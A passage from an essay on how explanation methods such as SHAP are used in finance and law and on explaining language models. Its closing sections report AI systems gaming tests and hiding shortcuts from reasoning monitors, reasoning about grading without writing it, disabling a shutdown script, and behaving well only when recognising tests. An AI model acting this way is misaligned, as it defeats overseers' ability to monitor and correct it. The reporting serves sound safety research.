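A more recent experiment had more participants and a similar result. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The cases came from a private set of real financial transactions and four public datasets on subjects such as credit and maternal health. Participants always saw the model's score, and in some cases they also saw one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differed in how they treated missing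 features.

None of the eight versions significantly changed accuracy. The most favourable one multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.19, with a 95% range of about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, this range means they would be right 77% to 87% of the time with one. A useful improvement is therefore still possible.

Several versions did raise confidence, with odds up to 1.58 times as high. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output too readily. Higher confidence alone doesn't establish this bias, because people can feel surer without changing their decisions. In Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment, for instance, explanations made the analysts more confident but didn't significantly lower their escalation rate.

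The experiment also tested the automated scores that researchers use to rate explanations. Explanations with better scores were not clearer to participants and did not make them more confident. Explanations that concentrated on a few features, which many researchers assume are easier to follow, were associated with lower confidence. A bank that picks an explanation method by such a score may therefore not get the one its staff find clearest.

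All three fraud studies involved researchers from Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software, so they are not independent of one another. But Feedzai has little to gain from reporting that explanations don't help its users, which makes the results easier to believe.

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe an older experiment with a better outcome. In 2018, Lundberg and others asked five anaesthetists to use records of past operations to judge which patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. The anaesthetists did better with a system that gave both a prediction and a SHAP explanation than they did unaided. No group saw the prediction without the explanation, so the prediction alone may have produced the whole improvement. That may not matter to a hospital deciding whether to buy the complete system, but a hospital deciding whether to add explanations to a system it already has needs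 a comparison of predictions with and without them.

The demonstration that introduced LIME suggests that an explanation is most likely to help when it reveals something the user could not otherwise see. It showed that a text classifier relied on irrelevant words, which the accuracy figure had hidden. A list of a transaction's six most important features adds less for a fraud analyst, who already has the transaction on the screen.

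### Objections to the tests

One objection is that participants in the 2020 contextual inquiry didn't know the census data, rating their familiarity with it at about 2 out of 7. Someone who worked with the data every day might have spotted the duplicate job categories at once. But a spike at exactly 38 looks suspicious even without special knowledge, and the fraud analysts got no measurable benefit from explanations even though judging such transactions is their job.

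The sessions were also short. Fraud analysts normally receive regular feedback, including examples of cases they got wrong, but they received none in the experiments. One analyst expected to work faster as trust in the explanations grew. With practice, people might learn to read explanations better or to ignore them, as Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect their analysts did. To find out, researchers would need to run a months-long trial with feedback.

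Participants also worked alone, whereas Hong and colleagues found that people in companies usually work together to understand what a model is doing. A colleague might have asked why so many high earners were 38, and teams can pass on skills that a printed tutorial does not. This is a good reason not to apply the error rates directly to companies. But colleagues can also spread a mistake. Several participants trusted SHAP because other people used it, and a team whose members all reason this way will not catch the error.

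Some newer tools use language models to put SHAP's numbers into words. In a preliminary test of one such tool, *ContextualSHAP* (2025), lay readers rated the clarity of plain SHAP charts at 1.55 on average, and of charts with a tailored explanation at 3.28. Doctors rated every version highly and preferred short ones. These ratings are opinions about clarity and don't show whether the explanations improve decisions. The fraud analysts had also become more confident without making better decisions.

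*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such texts improve performance on five tasks involving forecasts of a household's electricity consumption. The readers were themselves language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and people may respond differently. The texts did not improve accuracy on any of the tasks. When estimating how far off each forecast was, readers were right 39% of the time with the text, compared with 42% when they had only the SHAP values and performance figures the text was based on. The texts also seemed to make readers less likely to flag forecasts from unusual inputs as unreliable.

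*Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) describes a tool whose developers asked industrial experts for feedback. The experts skipped the breakdown of contributions and went straight to the recommendation, so the developers removed the raw SHAP values and put a one-sentence summary first. This probably makes the explanations easier to use, but it may also make it easier to stop at the first plausible answer. The developers collected the experts' opinions but did not measure their decisions.

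Better software also does not ensure that developers think about the people who will use the explanations. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) reports two experiments in which 194 people on a graduate course designed explanations for the users of a medical device. Most used the explanation libraries well, but they often failed to consider how anyone would use the results in practice.

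## How job roles, incentives and law decide which explanations are produced

In the experiments, researchers decided which explanations people saw, but in a company an employee has to choose a method, find time for it and often persuade colleagues or a regulator to accept the result. The choice therefore depends on people's skills and interests as well as on the quality of the method.

### How experts and novices use the same tool

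In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP. Each participant worked alone in an online notebook, using a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. They thought aloud as they explored the data and the SHAP charts, then answered ten multiple-choice questions and gave an interview.

Naqvi and colleagues classified people mainly by a test of AI knowledge, on which experts had to score at least 67%, and interviewed everyone as a second check. In the first round of recruitment, 400 people scored highly, but most of those interviewed knew much less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the sessions. The researchers discarded that round and recruited again through universities and professional contacts. The final participants were all aged 21 to 30, so the experts were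 well trained but early in their careers.

Experts first considered what the data was for. They formed hypotheses, such as that a passenger's cabin was related to ticket class, and tested them with their own code and plots. They used SHAP mainly to check what they already believed, often studying one chart closely and skimming similar ones. Novices moved quickly to the SHAP charts and based their understanding of the data on them. They also spent 12.1% of the session on the SHAP tutorial, compared with 8.7% for experts.

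Both habits led to mistakes. One novice remembered a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive than women, when women actually survived far more often, and took a single prediction as confirmation. Several experts blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model, and only two correctly distinguished these from problems with SHAP itself. An engineer who makes this mistake may discard a chart that shows a real fault in the data or the model.

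Novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and experts 74.2%. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance, since its 95% range runs from about 8 points in the experts' favour to 21 points in the novices' favour. The questions were also largely about reading SHAP's output, which novices had studied more closely. In Kaur and colleagues' 2020 survey, by contrast, people with more machine-learning experience read the charts better.

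Experts preferred dense charts, such as tables of counterfactuals, because they could draw their own conclusions from them. Novices found these cluttered and preferred bar charts, which some experts distrusted as too simple. So if a senior engineer at a bank chooses the charts for a whole team, junior colleagues may get ones they can't read.

Naqvi and colleagues suggest that teams combine the two approaches. A junior analyst who reads every chart might notice something odd, and a senior colleague might know whether the data account for it. The researchers recommend that team members write down their interpretations before discussing them and keep a record of disagreements. Writing first seems sensible, because a junior analyst may otherwise defer to the senior one. But the researchers observed no teams, so they can't say whether mixed teams make fewer mistakes.

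### One list of features, one unexplained model

Colleagues' reactions can matter more to a project than technical skill. *Trust in Data Science* draws on more than 50 interviews and on Samir Passi's six months as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce and media company in 2017.

One project used models to predict which customers of a marketing subsidiary would cancel their services. Only about 30% of the customers flagged by the better model cancelled, which disappointed the director of data science. But when his team showed two business analysts a list of the features that most influenced the models' predictions, the analysts called the results useful within minutes. When the director asked whether the results matched their intuition, one replied, "Definitely! These are things we already focus on." The analysts did not look at any individual accounts during the meeting, and performance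 figures came up only once.

The other analyst asked why a feature that the business considered important was missing from the top ten. The project manager replied that the company might already be acting on it, so it no longer helped predict cancellations. This is possible, but the same reasoning could justify almost any list, since familiar features would be taken as evidence that the models were right and missing ones as evidence that the business was doing well. The analysts agreed to a pilot test, which was a better way to check.

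In another project, a data scientist built a neural network to identify car-loan applicants with credit scores above 500, whom lenders were likely to accept. About 76% of those it identified did score above 500, but only after he had deleted applicants in the 476–525 range, who were hardest to classify. The business team received the figures and a description of the technique, but no reasons for individual predictions. They disliked the figures, did not understand how the model worked, and would not agree even to a pilot.

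The data scientists had used gradient boosting and random forests to predict cancellations, and both can produce a ranked list of features with little extra work, whereas the neural network did not come with one. The two projects differed in many other ways, so they can't show that the list decided the outcome, but they suggest why a team might prefer an algorithm that produces one. There is also reason to doubt the analysts' quick approval, because people in a later survey by Kaur and colleagues found explanations just as reasonable after the researchers had rearranged the feature names.

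### What each role gains or loses

Most of what researchers know about incentives comes from two studies that covered more than explanations. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in the US, whose work included fairness, accountability or explainability. Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, interviewed 17 people, mainly at start-ups but also at listed companies outside the technology industry and in a city government.

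An explanation can help an engineer find a bug or win over a sceptical business team. The data scientist in Hong and colleagues' study who earned his auditors' trust also got more freedom to choose models. But some people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said their employers rewarded complex technical solutions whether or not the problem required them. An engineer at such a company who replaces a neural network with a short decision tree may get less credit at the next performance review. Keeping the neural network and adding a SHAP chart is safer for the engineer's career, even where Rudin's advice to use a readable model would serve the company better.

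The work may also go unrewarded. Eleven of the 26 interviewees did their responsible-AI work outside their official jobs, and one said that volunteers struggled to fit it into their performance evaluations. Companies had not settled who was responsible for it either. As late as 2023, BBC staff disagreed about whose job it was to explain recommendations.

Product managers have to show results quickly. People in product teams told Rakova and colleagues that they had to express their work in standard measures, such as clicks, new users and the share of customers who leave. An explanation that helps engineers fix a fault might improve these measures, but one written for a rejected loan applicant probably won't. At a shopping start-up in Hopkins and Booth's study, a model trained to increase clicks began recommending fuzzy pictures and "weird" content. The team responded with stricter checks of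 the model's inputs and outputs, which can expose such a fault without any explanation method.

For salespeople, an explanation is useful if it reassures a buyer. The chief technology officer of a machine-learning consultancy told Hopkins and Booth that "nobody wants a black box model", and the firm used Shapley values to increase customers' trust. Customers did not know how to interpret the values, and the firm had to design a new interface for each type of data. A seller might accept the customers' confusion as long as they sign, but the design work adds to the cost of selling. This account comes from one technical manager. Rakova and colleagues interviewed only two people in marketing and sales, who counted explaining what an algorithm does as part of their work. Neither study measured whether explanations increased sales.

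Risk officers have to defend a model to people outside the team that built it, which is much less work when the model is easy to explain. Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, interviewed technical staff, compliance and risk officers and others at three large Dutch banks. At one bank, interviewees were wary of using more complex models to calculate credit risk because they expected a long approval process inside the bank and with the banking supervisor.

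But a bank may also see a risk in explaining too much. One of the Dutch banks used a simple model to mark mortgage applications with traffic-light colours. It deliberately gave the employees who handled the applications little detail about how the model worked, because it feared they might game the system. The loan officer in the earlier examples, who wants to know how far to rely on a score, would get little help from this bank, even though its model was simple enough to explain.

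Several of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said that executives worry most about public embarrassment. Some staff used this worry to win support for their work by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Such executives benefit if they can show that the company has an explanation, which may be why explainability sometimes became a "checkbox", as Bhatt and colleagues heard in their interviews.

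Other executives want to use the content of an explanation. The chief technology officer of the marketing subsidiary in *Trust in Data Science* wanted to know which factors went into a result and how the data scientists weighed them, but cared less about the exact algorithm. A global list of features would largely satisfy him. Executives at start-ups also have to please investors, and Hopkins and Booth report that teams often used a model's accuracy to do this. A readable model that predicts slightly worse would be harder to present to them.

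All these interviews took place by 2021, and the researchers relied on volunteers and personal contacts. Later studies suggest the same pressures persist. Engineers at news organisations doubted that explaining recommendations to readers would benefit the business, and most of the bank executives in the 2026 poll would consider giving up some transparency for better performance.

### When a company cannot afford explanations

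Several companies in Hopkins and Booth's study wanted to invest in explanations but found the cost too high, especially because they considered the tools too close to research. A large company can spread the cost of an explanation interface over many models and employ someone to maintain it, while a start-up with fewer than 15 employees may have to choose between building the interface and adding a new feature.

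A well-funded, publicly listed pet-care company had used LIME and feature importance internally, but a senior data scientist there found these methods unhelpful for end users. The methods did not show how uncertain a prediction was, which the company wanted users to understand. The company was working with designers on ways to present predictions less definitively.

Four interviewees saw less need for explanation methods because they thought they could learn enough by examining sets of inputs and outputs. This takes little effort, and an engineer can find serious faults this way, as the shopping start-up did. But such checks can miss a model that gives sensible answers for the wrong reasons, like the text classifier that relied on the word "Posting". Hong and colleagues had found practitioners less satisfied with this approach, perhaps because their study recruited people interested in interpretability.

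In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, most financial firms using AI also used explanation methods. This does not show that small companies have caught up, because financial firms have regulators and usually more money. A start-up competing with them for skilled staff will probably struggle.

### What banks and supervisors count as an explanation

Kuiper and colleagues spoke to 21 people in six interviews with two Dutch supervisory authorities and seven with three banks. They asked about consumer credit, credit-risk models and the detection of money laundering. They also listed ten kinds of information that an explanation could include. The supervisors said which kinds they considered relevant, and the banks said which they thought the supervisors would consider relevant.

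The supervisors chose all ten for every use. The banks gave five sets of answers, two for consumer credit, two for money laundering and one for credit risk:

| Information | Bank answers that called it relevant (of 5) |
|---|---|
| Principles and rules behind the system's design | 5 |
| How the bank designed, developed and tested the system | 5 |
| Data and features behind an outcome | 4 |
| Data for training and testing | 4 |
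| How the bank trains the people who give explanations | 4 |
| Who is accountable for the system | 4 |
| Performance and accuracy | 3 |
| How the bank handles feedback | 3 |
| Reasons for a particular outcome | 2 |
| Who took part in design, development and implementation | 1, and 1 "partly" |

Kuiper and colleagues conclude that the banks tended to see explainability as a requirement for the model alone, while the supervisors applied it to the whole system around the model. The banks' answers only partly support this. All five counted the design process as part of explainability, but only two included the reasons for a particular outcome, which SHAP and LIME are meant to supply. A bank that leaves out those reasons will put its effort into documentation, and may be surprised when a supervisor asks why the model flagged a particular customer.

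The gap may be smaller than it looks. Supervisors lose nothing by calling every kind of information relevant, and some of the bank staff may not have known the regulations well. With only three banks, one respondent could noticeably change the totals. One of the researchers, Joost van der Burgt, worked for De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, which also supervises banks.

The interviews show more clearly how rules had already narrowed the choice of model. For credit risk, capital rules (which determine how much of its own money a bank must hold against losses) require results that others can trace and replicate. The banks mostly used logistic regression, a readable model, and one such model had only 10 to 15 variables. A new model had to run alongside the old one for at least three years before approval. The first bank to try a new method also had to expect to wait at least a year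 and a half for permission. Few banks would accept such a delay for a small gain in accuracy, so the banks seldom considered whether to use SHAP or LIME.

In consumer credit, most refusals came from fixed limits on how much a person could borrow, so a bank could explain them by citing the limit. Banks used more complex models to detect money laundering, where one supervisor allowed any type of model that the bank could explain properly. The supervisor judged case by case whether an explanation was sufficient, without defining this in advance. One bank used SHAP to show its investigators which features had contributed most to each alert.

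This left banks unsure what they could use. Kuiper and colleagues report that banks wait for supervisors to say which models are acceptable, while supervisors wait for banks to bring them a working system. Participants proposed that the two sides talk while a model is still in development. Early talks would probably save banks money, but a supervisor who has helped shape a model may find it harder to reject.

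### US guidance on model risk

On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk, which is the possibility of financial harm from decisions that rely on a model's output. The new guidance supersedes the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The change also ended separate 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

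The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* mentions explanations only briefly. Before using a model, a bank should normally assess whether the model's design is sound. For some models it can examine the underlying theory, but for others "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A validator could therefore look at averaged Shapley values for the bank's loan model or compare its predictions with those of a simple scorecard, but the guidance doesn't require either.

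The guidance recommends "effective challenge", a critical analysis by people with enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get it changed. It also warns that the group that develops models and the group that validates them may have conflicting incentives. A developer will usually want quick approval, and a validator who relies on the developer's SHAP charts sees only what the developer chose to compute. The bank could ask the validator to run the explanation separately, with a different baseline.

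Under the guidance, a bank that buys a model should still understand its design, data and performance, even if the supplier withholds code, data or methods. A bank that relies mainly on the supplier's assurances, as many UK firms do, would not meet this expectation.

The guidance has limited practical force. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. The OCC announced in April 2026 that the agencies planned to ask banks for information about these systems. For now, the rules on refusing credit give US banks a stronger reason to produce explanations than model-risk supervision does.

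### US lending law and the loan refusal

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants to reasons when a US lender refuses them credit. According to a 2023 circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues the regulation, the reasons must be specific, include the principal ones, and "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

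Local feature attribution is better suited than other methods to giving a loan applicant the principal reasons for a refusal. A global explanation does not show why the bank refused this applicant, and an influence function identifies past borrowers instead of factors. A counterfactual concerns the applicant but may leave out a principal reason. If the smallest change that would secure the loan is a higher income, the counterfactual will omit debt, even if debt contributed more to the refusal.

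In the earlier loan example, debt added 0.225 to the applicant's predicted risk and income added 0.175. The bank can sort the features that raised the risk and turn them into a short notice:

1. Your existing debt is too high.
2. Your income is too low.

The applicant does not need to see the numbers. If the model used 60 features, the bank would list only the largest contributions. The regulation's official commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help.

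The commentary also describes ways to find the reasons in a traditional scorecard, where each factor earns the applicant points. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. For a linear model, this ranks the factors in the same order as interventional Shapley values. SHAP therefore extends lenders' existing method to models that have no table of points, which probably helps explain its appeal in credit.

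The requirement to describe factors "actually considered" also favours the interventional version of Shapley values. In the earlier postcode example, the observational version gave 40% of the credit to an applicant's ethnic group, which the model never used. A lender that listed ethnic group as a reason would misdescribe its model and appear to admit illegal discrimination.

The law still leaves lenders room to choose. The commentary equally allows a comparison with applicants who only just qualified. Suppose these people tend to have high debts but also high incomes, with an average predicted risk of 0.40:

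| Comparison group | Average risk | Only income known | Only debt known | Both known | Income's share | Debt's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.175 | 0.225 |
| Applicants who only just qualified | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Income now ranks highest, so a notice with room for only one reason would give the same applicant debt under the first method and income under the second. The second comparison is arguably more useful to the applicant because it shows how they differ from people who got the loan.

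A feature attribution that misdescribes the model could put the lender in breach of the rule, so Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations is also a legal concern here. A lender with a readable scorecard can take its reasons directly from the model, but one that uses gradient boosting has to show that its approximations are good enough or use a method that calculates Shapley values without sampling, such as Tree SHAP.

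The CFPB has recently withdrawn much of its advice on this subject. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when it is based on a complex algorithm. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* gives 12 May 2025 as the date this circular was withdrawn. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the withdrawal of the 2023 circular, which warned lenders about relying on the regulation's sample forms.

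These withdrawals removed the agency's interpretation of Regulation B but left the regulation unchanged. The CFPB then amended it, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons for a refusal. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the NCLC, a consumer-law centre that opposes the amendments, describes the same three. Lenders therefore still have to give specific and accurate reasons, but they have less official guidance on what counts as specific.

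In one of the amendments, the CFPB removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantaged a protected group. An analyst who used observational Shapley values to look for proxies for ethnic group was helping the lender avoid this liability. Demand for such analysis may fall because Regulation B now gives US lenders less legal reason to pay for it, though other laws may still give them one.

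### European rights to an explanation

In Europe, a person subject to certain automated decisions can request meaningful information about the logic involved under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but the law does not require a ranked list of reasons. Lawyers argued for years over whether this provision amounted to a right to an explanation.

The EU's Court of Justice largely settled what people are entitled to be told about automated decisions on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's finances inadequate. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn, in an intelligible form, which personal data the agency had used and how it had used them to reach its result. Neither a complex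 formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

The court suggested that a company might meet the standard by telling the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as a bank telling an applicant what income would have secured the loan. The court did not require this approach, and a clear account based on feature attribution might also be acceptable. But percentages like those Organisation A's support staff could use would probably not be enough alone, because they do not show what would have changed the result.

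A bank that lends in both the US and the EU may need two explanations of one model. In the US, it must either give applicants the principal reasons for a rejection or tell them they can ask for them, while EU applicants can request an account of how the bank used their data. Computing both explanations is not especially difficult, but the bank has to make sure they don't seem to contradict each other. For example, a US-style notice might list debt first, while a counterfactual explanation given to an EU applicant, which describes what would have changed the decision, mentions only income.

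Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court held that a company cannot simply refuse for this reason. It must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. An insurer worried that an explanation would help fraudsters could make that argument to the authority or court, which would decide.

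Since the ruling, the attitudes that Hopkins and Booth found in 2021 look dated. None of their 17 interviewees was directly concerned about a duty to explain under the GDPR, although they used opaque models extensively. One listed company had spent more than six months of engineering time on the regulation's data-handling rules but did not worry about explanations. Many of the interviewees worked at companies that may have had few European customers or made no decisions covered by the duty, so some of them may have had no reason to worry.

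The right covers only decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects, so a bank can try to avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. The Dutch banks in Kuiper and colleagues' study kept people involved in most lending decisions, though they described this as a safeguard. A bank avoids the right only if the employee has real influence on the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

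Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers some of the decisions in which people do take part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and the decision significantly harms someone's interests. That person can then ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides this right. A SHAP chart could help explain the main elements, but it doesn't show whether a loan officer reviewed the score or could override it. To explain that, the bank needs a record of its own procedure, the kind of information that the Dutch supervisors also wanted.

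The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The postponed provisions included the rules that define which systems are high-risk, but the proposal did not list Article 86 among them. If these rules are postponed, a bank could argue that no system yet counts as high-risk and that the Article 86 right therefore does not apply. An applicant could reply that the Act already names credit scoring. The GDPR right does not depend on this timetable, so banks that use automated systems to refuse loans must already be able to explain those refusals.

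## Company reports and interviews on large language models

Most of the lending rules concern models that produce a score, while large language models write text in reply to a prompt. Many companies can use these models only through a supplier's interface and pay for each request. Feature attribution works poorly in this arrangement, so product teams need other evidence. The companies that develop the models can also study their internal workings.

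### Long answers, closed models and the price of a query

SHAP divides one number, such as a predicted risk of 0.70, among the model's inputs. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is the product P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × …, with one factor per token. An analyst could compute how much each prompt token contributed to each answer token, but a 300-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt would then have 300,000 attributions.

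The analyst could instead explain a single number, P(y | x), but it depends on the exact wording of the answer. "Your income is too low" and "You do not earn enough" mean the same to a loan applicant but have different probabilities. If the analyst removes a sentence from the prompt and the answer changes, someone has to judge whether its meaning changed too. Many products also choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

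Research on the internals of language models offers limited help in explaining deployed models. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, point out that many such studies explain only how a model predicts a single next token. They add that most methods need direct access to a model's weights (its learned parameters) and internal activity, which the owners of the most powerful models often withhold.

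LIME and Kernel SHAP work without that access, but they need many queries. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If a bank's chatbot received 2,000 tokens of documents and instructions and wrote 500 tokens, one answer would cost 2,000 × $0.000008 + 500 × $0.00004 = $0.036. A LIME explanation based on 1,000 altered prompts would cost about $36, so explaining 10,000 answers a day would cost about $360,000 a day.

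The bank could save money by dividing the prompt into ten passages and leaving out one at a time. Ten queries cost 36 cents, and repeating each one 20 times to average out random variation costs $7.20. But if two passages contain the same fact, removing only one may not change the output, as with the applicant who had both a missed payment and a court judgment. A cheaper model would lower the cost but wouldn't solve this problem. Some of the language-processing specialists whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed in 2023 and 2024 had found the usual methods infeasible for large models.

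### What product teams use instead

Recent interviews with product teams deal more with testing and trust than with explanation methods. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) draws on interviews with 19 practitioners who build products with existing models, writing prompts for them. Only seven were software engineers or data scientists, and the rest were research professionals, designers and marketing staff. Six of the 19 worked on software that retrieves documents and answers questions from them.

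These practitioners have to assess qualities that depend on context and are often hard to define, so standard benchmarks are of limited use to them. The title refers to the gap between having test results and being able to act on them. For example, a bank might learn that its chatbot explains early repayment badly in 12% of tests, but not know from that figure whether to rewrite the prompt, correct the documents or change supplier.

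The problem is harder when several models pass work to one another. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology organisation who both built and used such systems. For these early adopters, transparency could mean being able to reproduce or debug a result, set boundaries for the system, display what it is doing or audit it, none of which requires a feature attribution. For example, if one model reads a loan application, another checks the income and a third drafts the reply, an engineer looking for an error first needs to know what each model passed on.

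Four kinds of evidence can take the place of attributions, and each leaves something out:

| Evidence | What the bank could learn about its chatbot | What the bank still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Log of prompts, documents and actions | Which version of the mortgage terms the model received | Whether the model used it |
| Test suite | How often answers to known questions are right | Why the wrong answers are wrong |
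| Source citations | Which document supports a sentence | Whether the sentence came from that document |
| Written reasoning | The steps the model wrote before its answer | Whether those steps produced the answer |

If a chatbot answers all 200 test questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample of what customers ask, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, it would give 150 wrong answers a day if it answered 10,000 questions.

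A team can easily check whether a model relied on a cited passage by deleting the passage and asking the question again. If the answer changes, the model probably depended on the passage. If the answer stays the same, the model may have found the fact elsewhere in the prompt or learned it in training. The citation still lets a customer verify the answer, but an engineer who needs to correct a wrong answer might find that editing the cited document has no effect.

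A company that can't find out how a supplier built its model has to decide whom to trust. For *An Empirical Exploration of Trust Dynamics in LLM Supply Chains*, Balayn and colleagues (2024) interviewed 71 practitioners at ten organisations that develop, deploy or use language models. They spoke to data scientists and user-experience researchers who develop the models, legal and risk teams who assess them, product managers who adopt them, and end users.

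Balayn and colleagues extend the study of trust from a user's trust in a model to trust among all the people involved. They define a trust relation by who trusts, whom or what they trust, and for which activity. A bank's product manager might trust a supplier to keep the service running but not to describe its training data fully. A single rating of "trust in AI" would not show this difference. The interviews predate the recent spread of systems that combine several models and may involve more suppliers.

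People who build these systems are more satisfied with current transparency practices than the people who use them. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 end users, builders and policymakers around the world for *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* Only 28% of end users said that these practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. The three groups had similar ideas of what transparency should achieve, mainly accuracy and privacy, whereas staff at the BBC wanted different things from the same system.

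### Why written reasoning can mislead

Many current models write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text seems to be the explanation people have been asking for, because it is in plain language, takes little extra effort to obtain and doesn't require access to the model's weights.

A language model's written reasoning steps affect its answer, because the model generates each token partly from the tokens before it. But the network also performs calculations that never appear in the text. A model that summarises loan files could give weight to an applicant's address while its written reasoning mentions only income and debt. Training that rewards good answers does not specifically reward a complete account of how the model reached them.

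An accident at Google shows how training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable account of what it does. Engineers often reward a model automatically, for example when its code passes a set of tests, and the model may learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. In one small training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. A model can reduce such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

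Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start of training, 11 of them silently. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, the model would take 126 by the end, 46 of them silently (0.364 × 126). That is about four times as many silent shortcuts as at the start. An engineer who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had more than halved.

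In a comparable run without the penalty, the amount of text about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google released neither run as part of a model, so the percentages may not apply to its products. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Even at the start, the reasoning did not mention 11.2% of the shortcuts, so avoiding the penalty does not make the reasoning complete.

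Anthropic has found related limits in its own models. In its June 2026 system card (a technical report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos 5, it reports that the model sometimes reasoned about being graded without writing this down. The later *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 adds that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models the company had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

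A model's written reasoning can still suggest a hypothesis to test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being switched off. The model was told that it would shut down before it finished the mathematics problems it was solving, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script.

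The team began with Gemini's written reasoning because methods that examine a model's internals required substantial resources for so large a model. The reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused Gemini. When the researchers changed the prompt to state that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This test provided evidence for that explanation and led the team to treat the behaviour as a fault in the instructions. They did not go on to examine the model's internals.

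### What Anthropic learns from model internals before release

Developers can search a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing a prompt, for information that its text leaves out. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic researchers did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions) had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one.

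The researchers had found a direction v in the activations that corresponded to the model recognising a test. Steering weakens this recognition by replacing the activations h at some layer with h − αv while the model runs, where α is a chosen strength. With steering, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

Steering therefore kept Anthropic from taking the 0% at face value, which clearly helped with a release decision. The 8% is less certain. Steering only partly suppressed the recognition, so the true rate could be higher, but changing a network's activations can also disturb other behaviour. The Google DeepMind team uses the case to support its own argument for practical research, so it had reason to choose a successful example.

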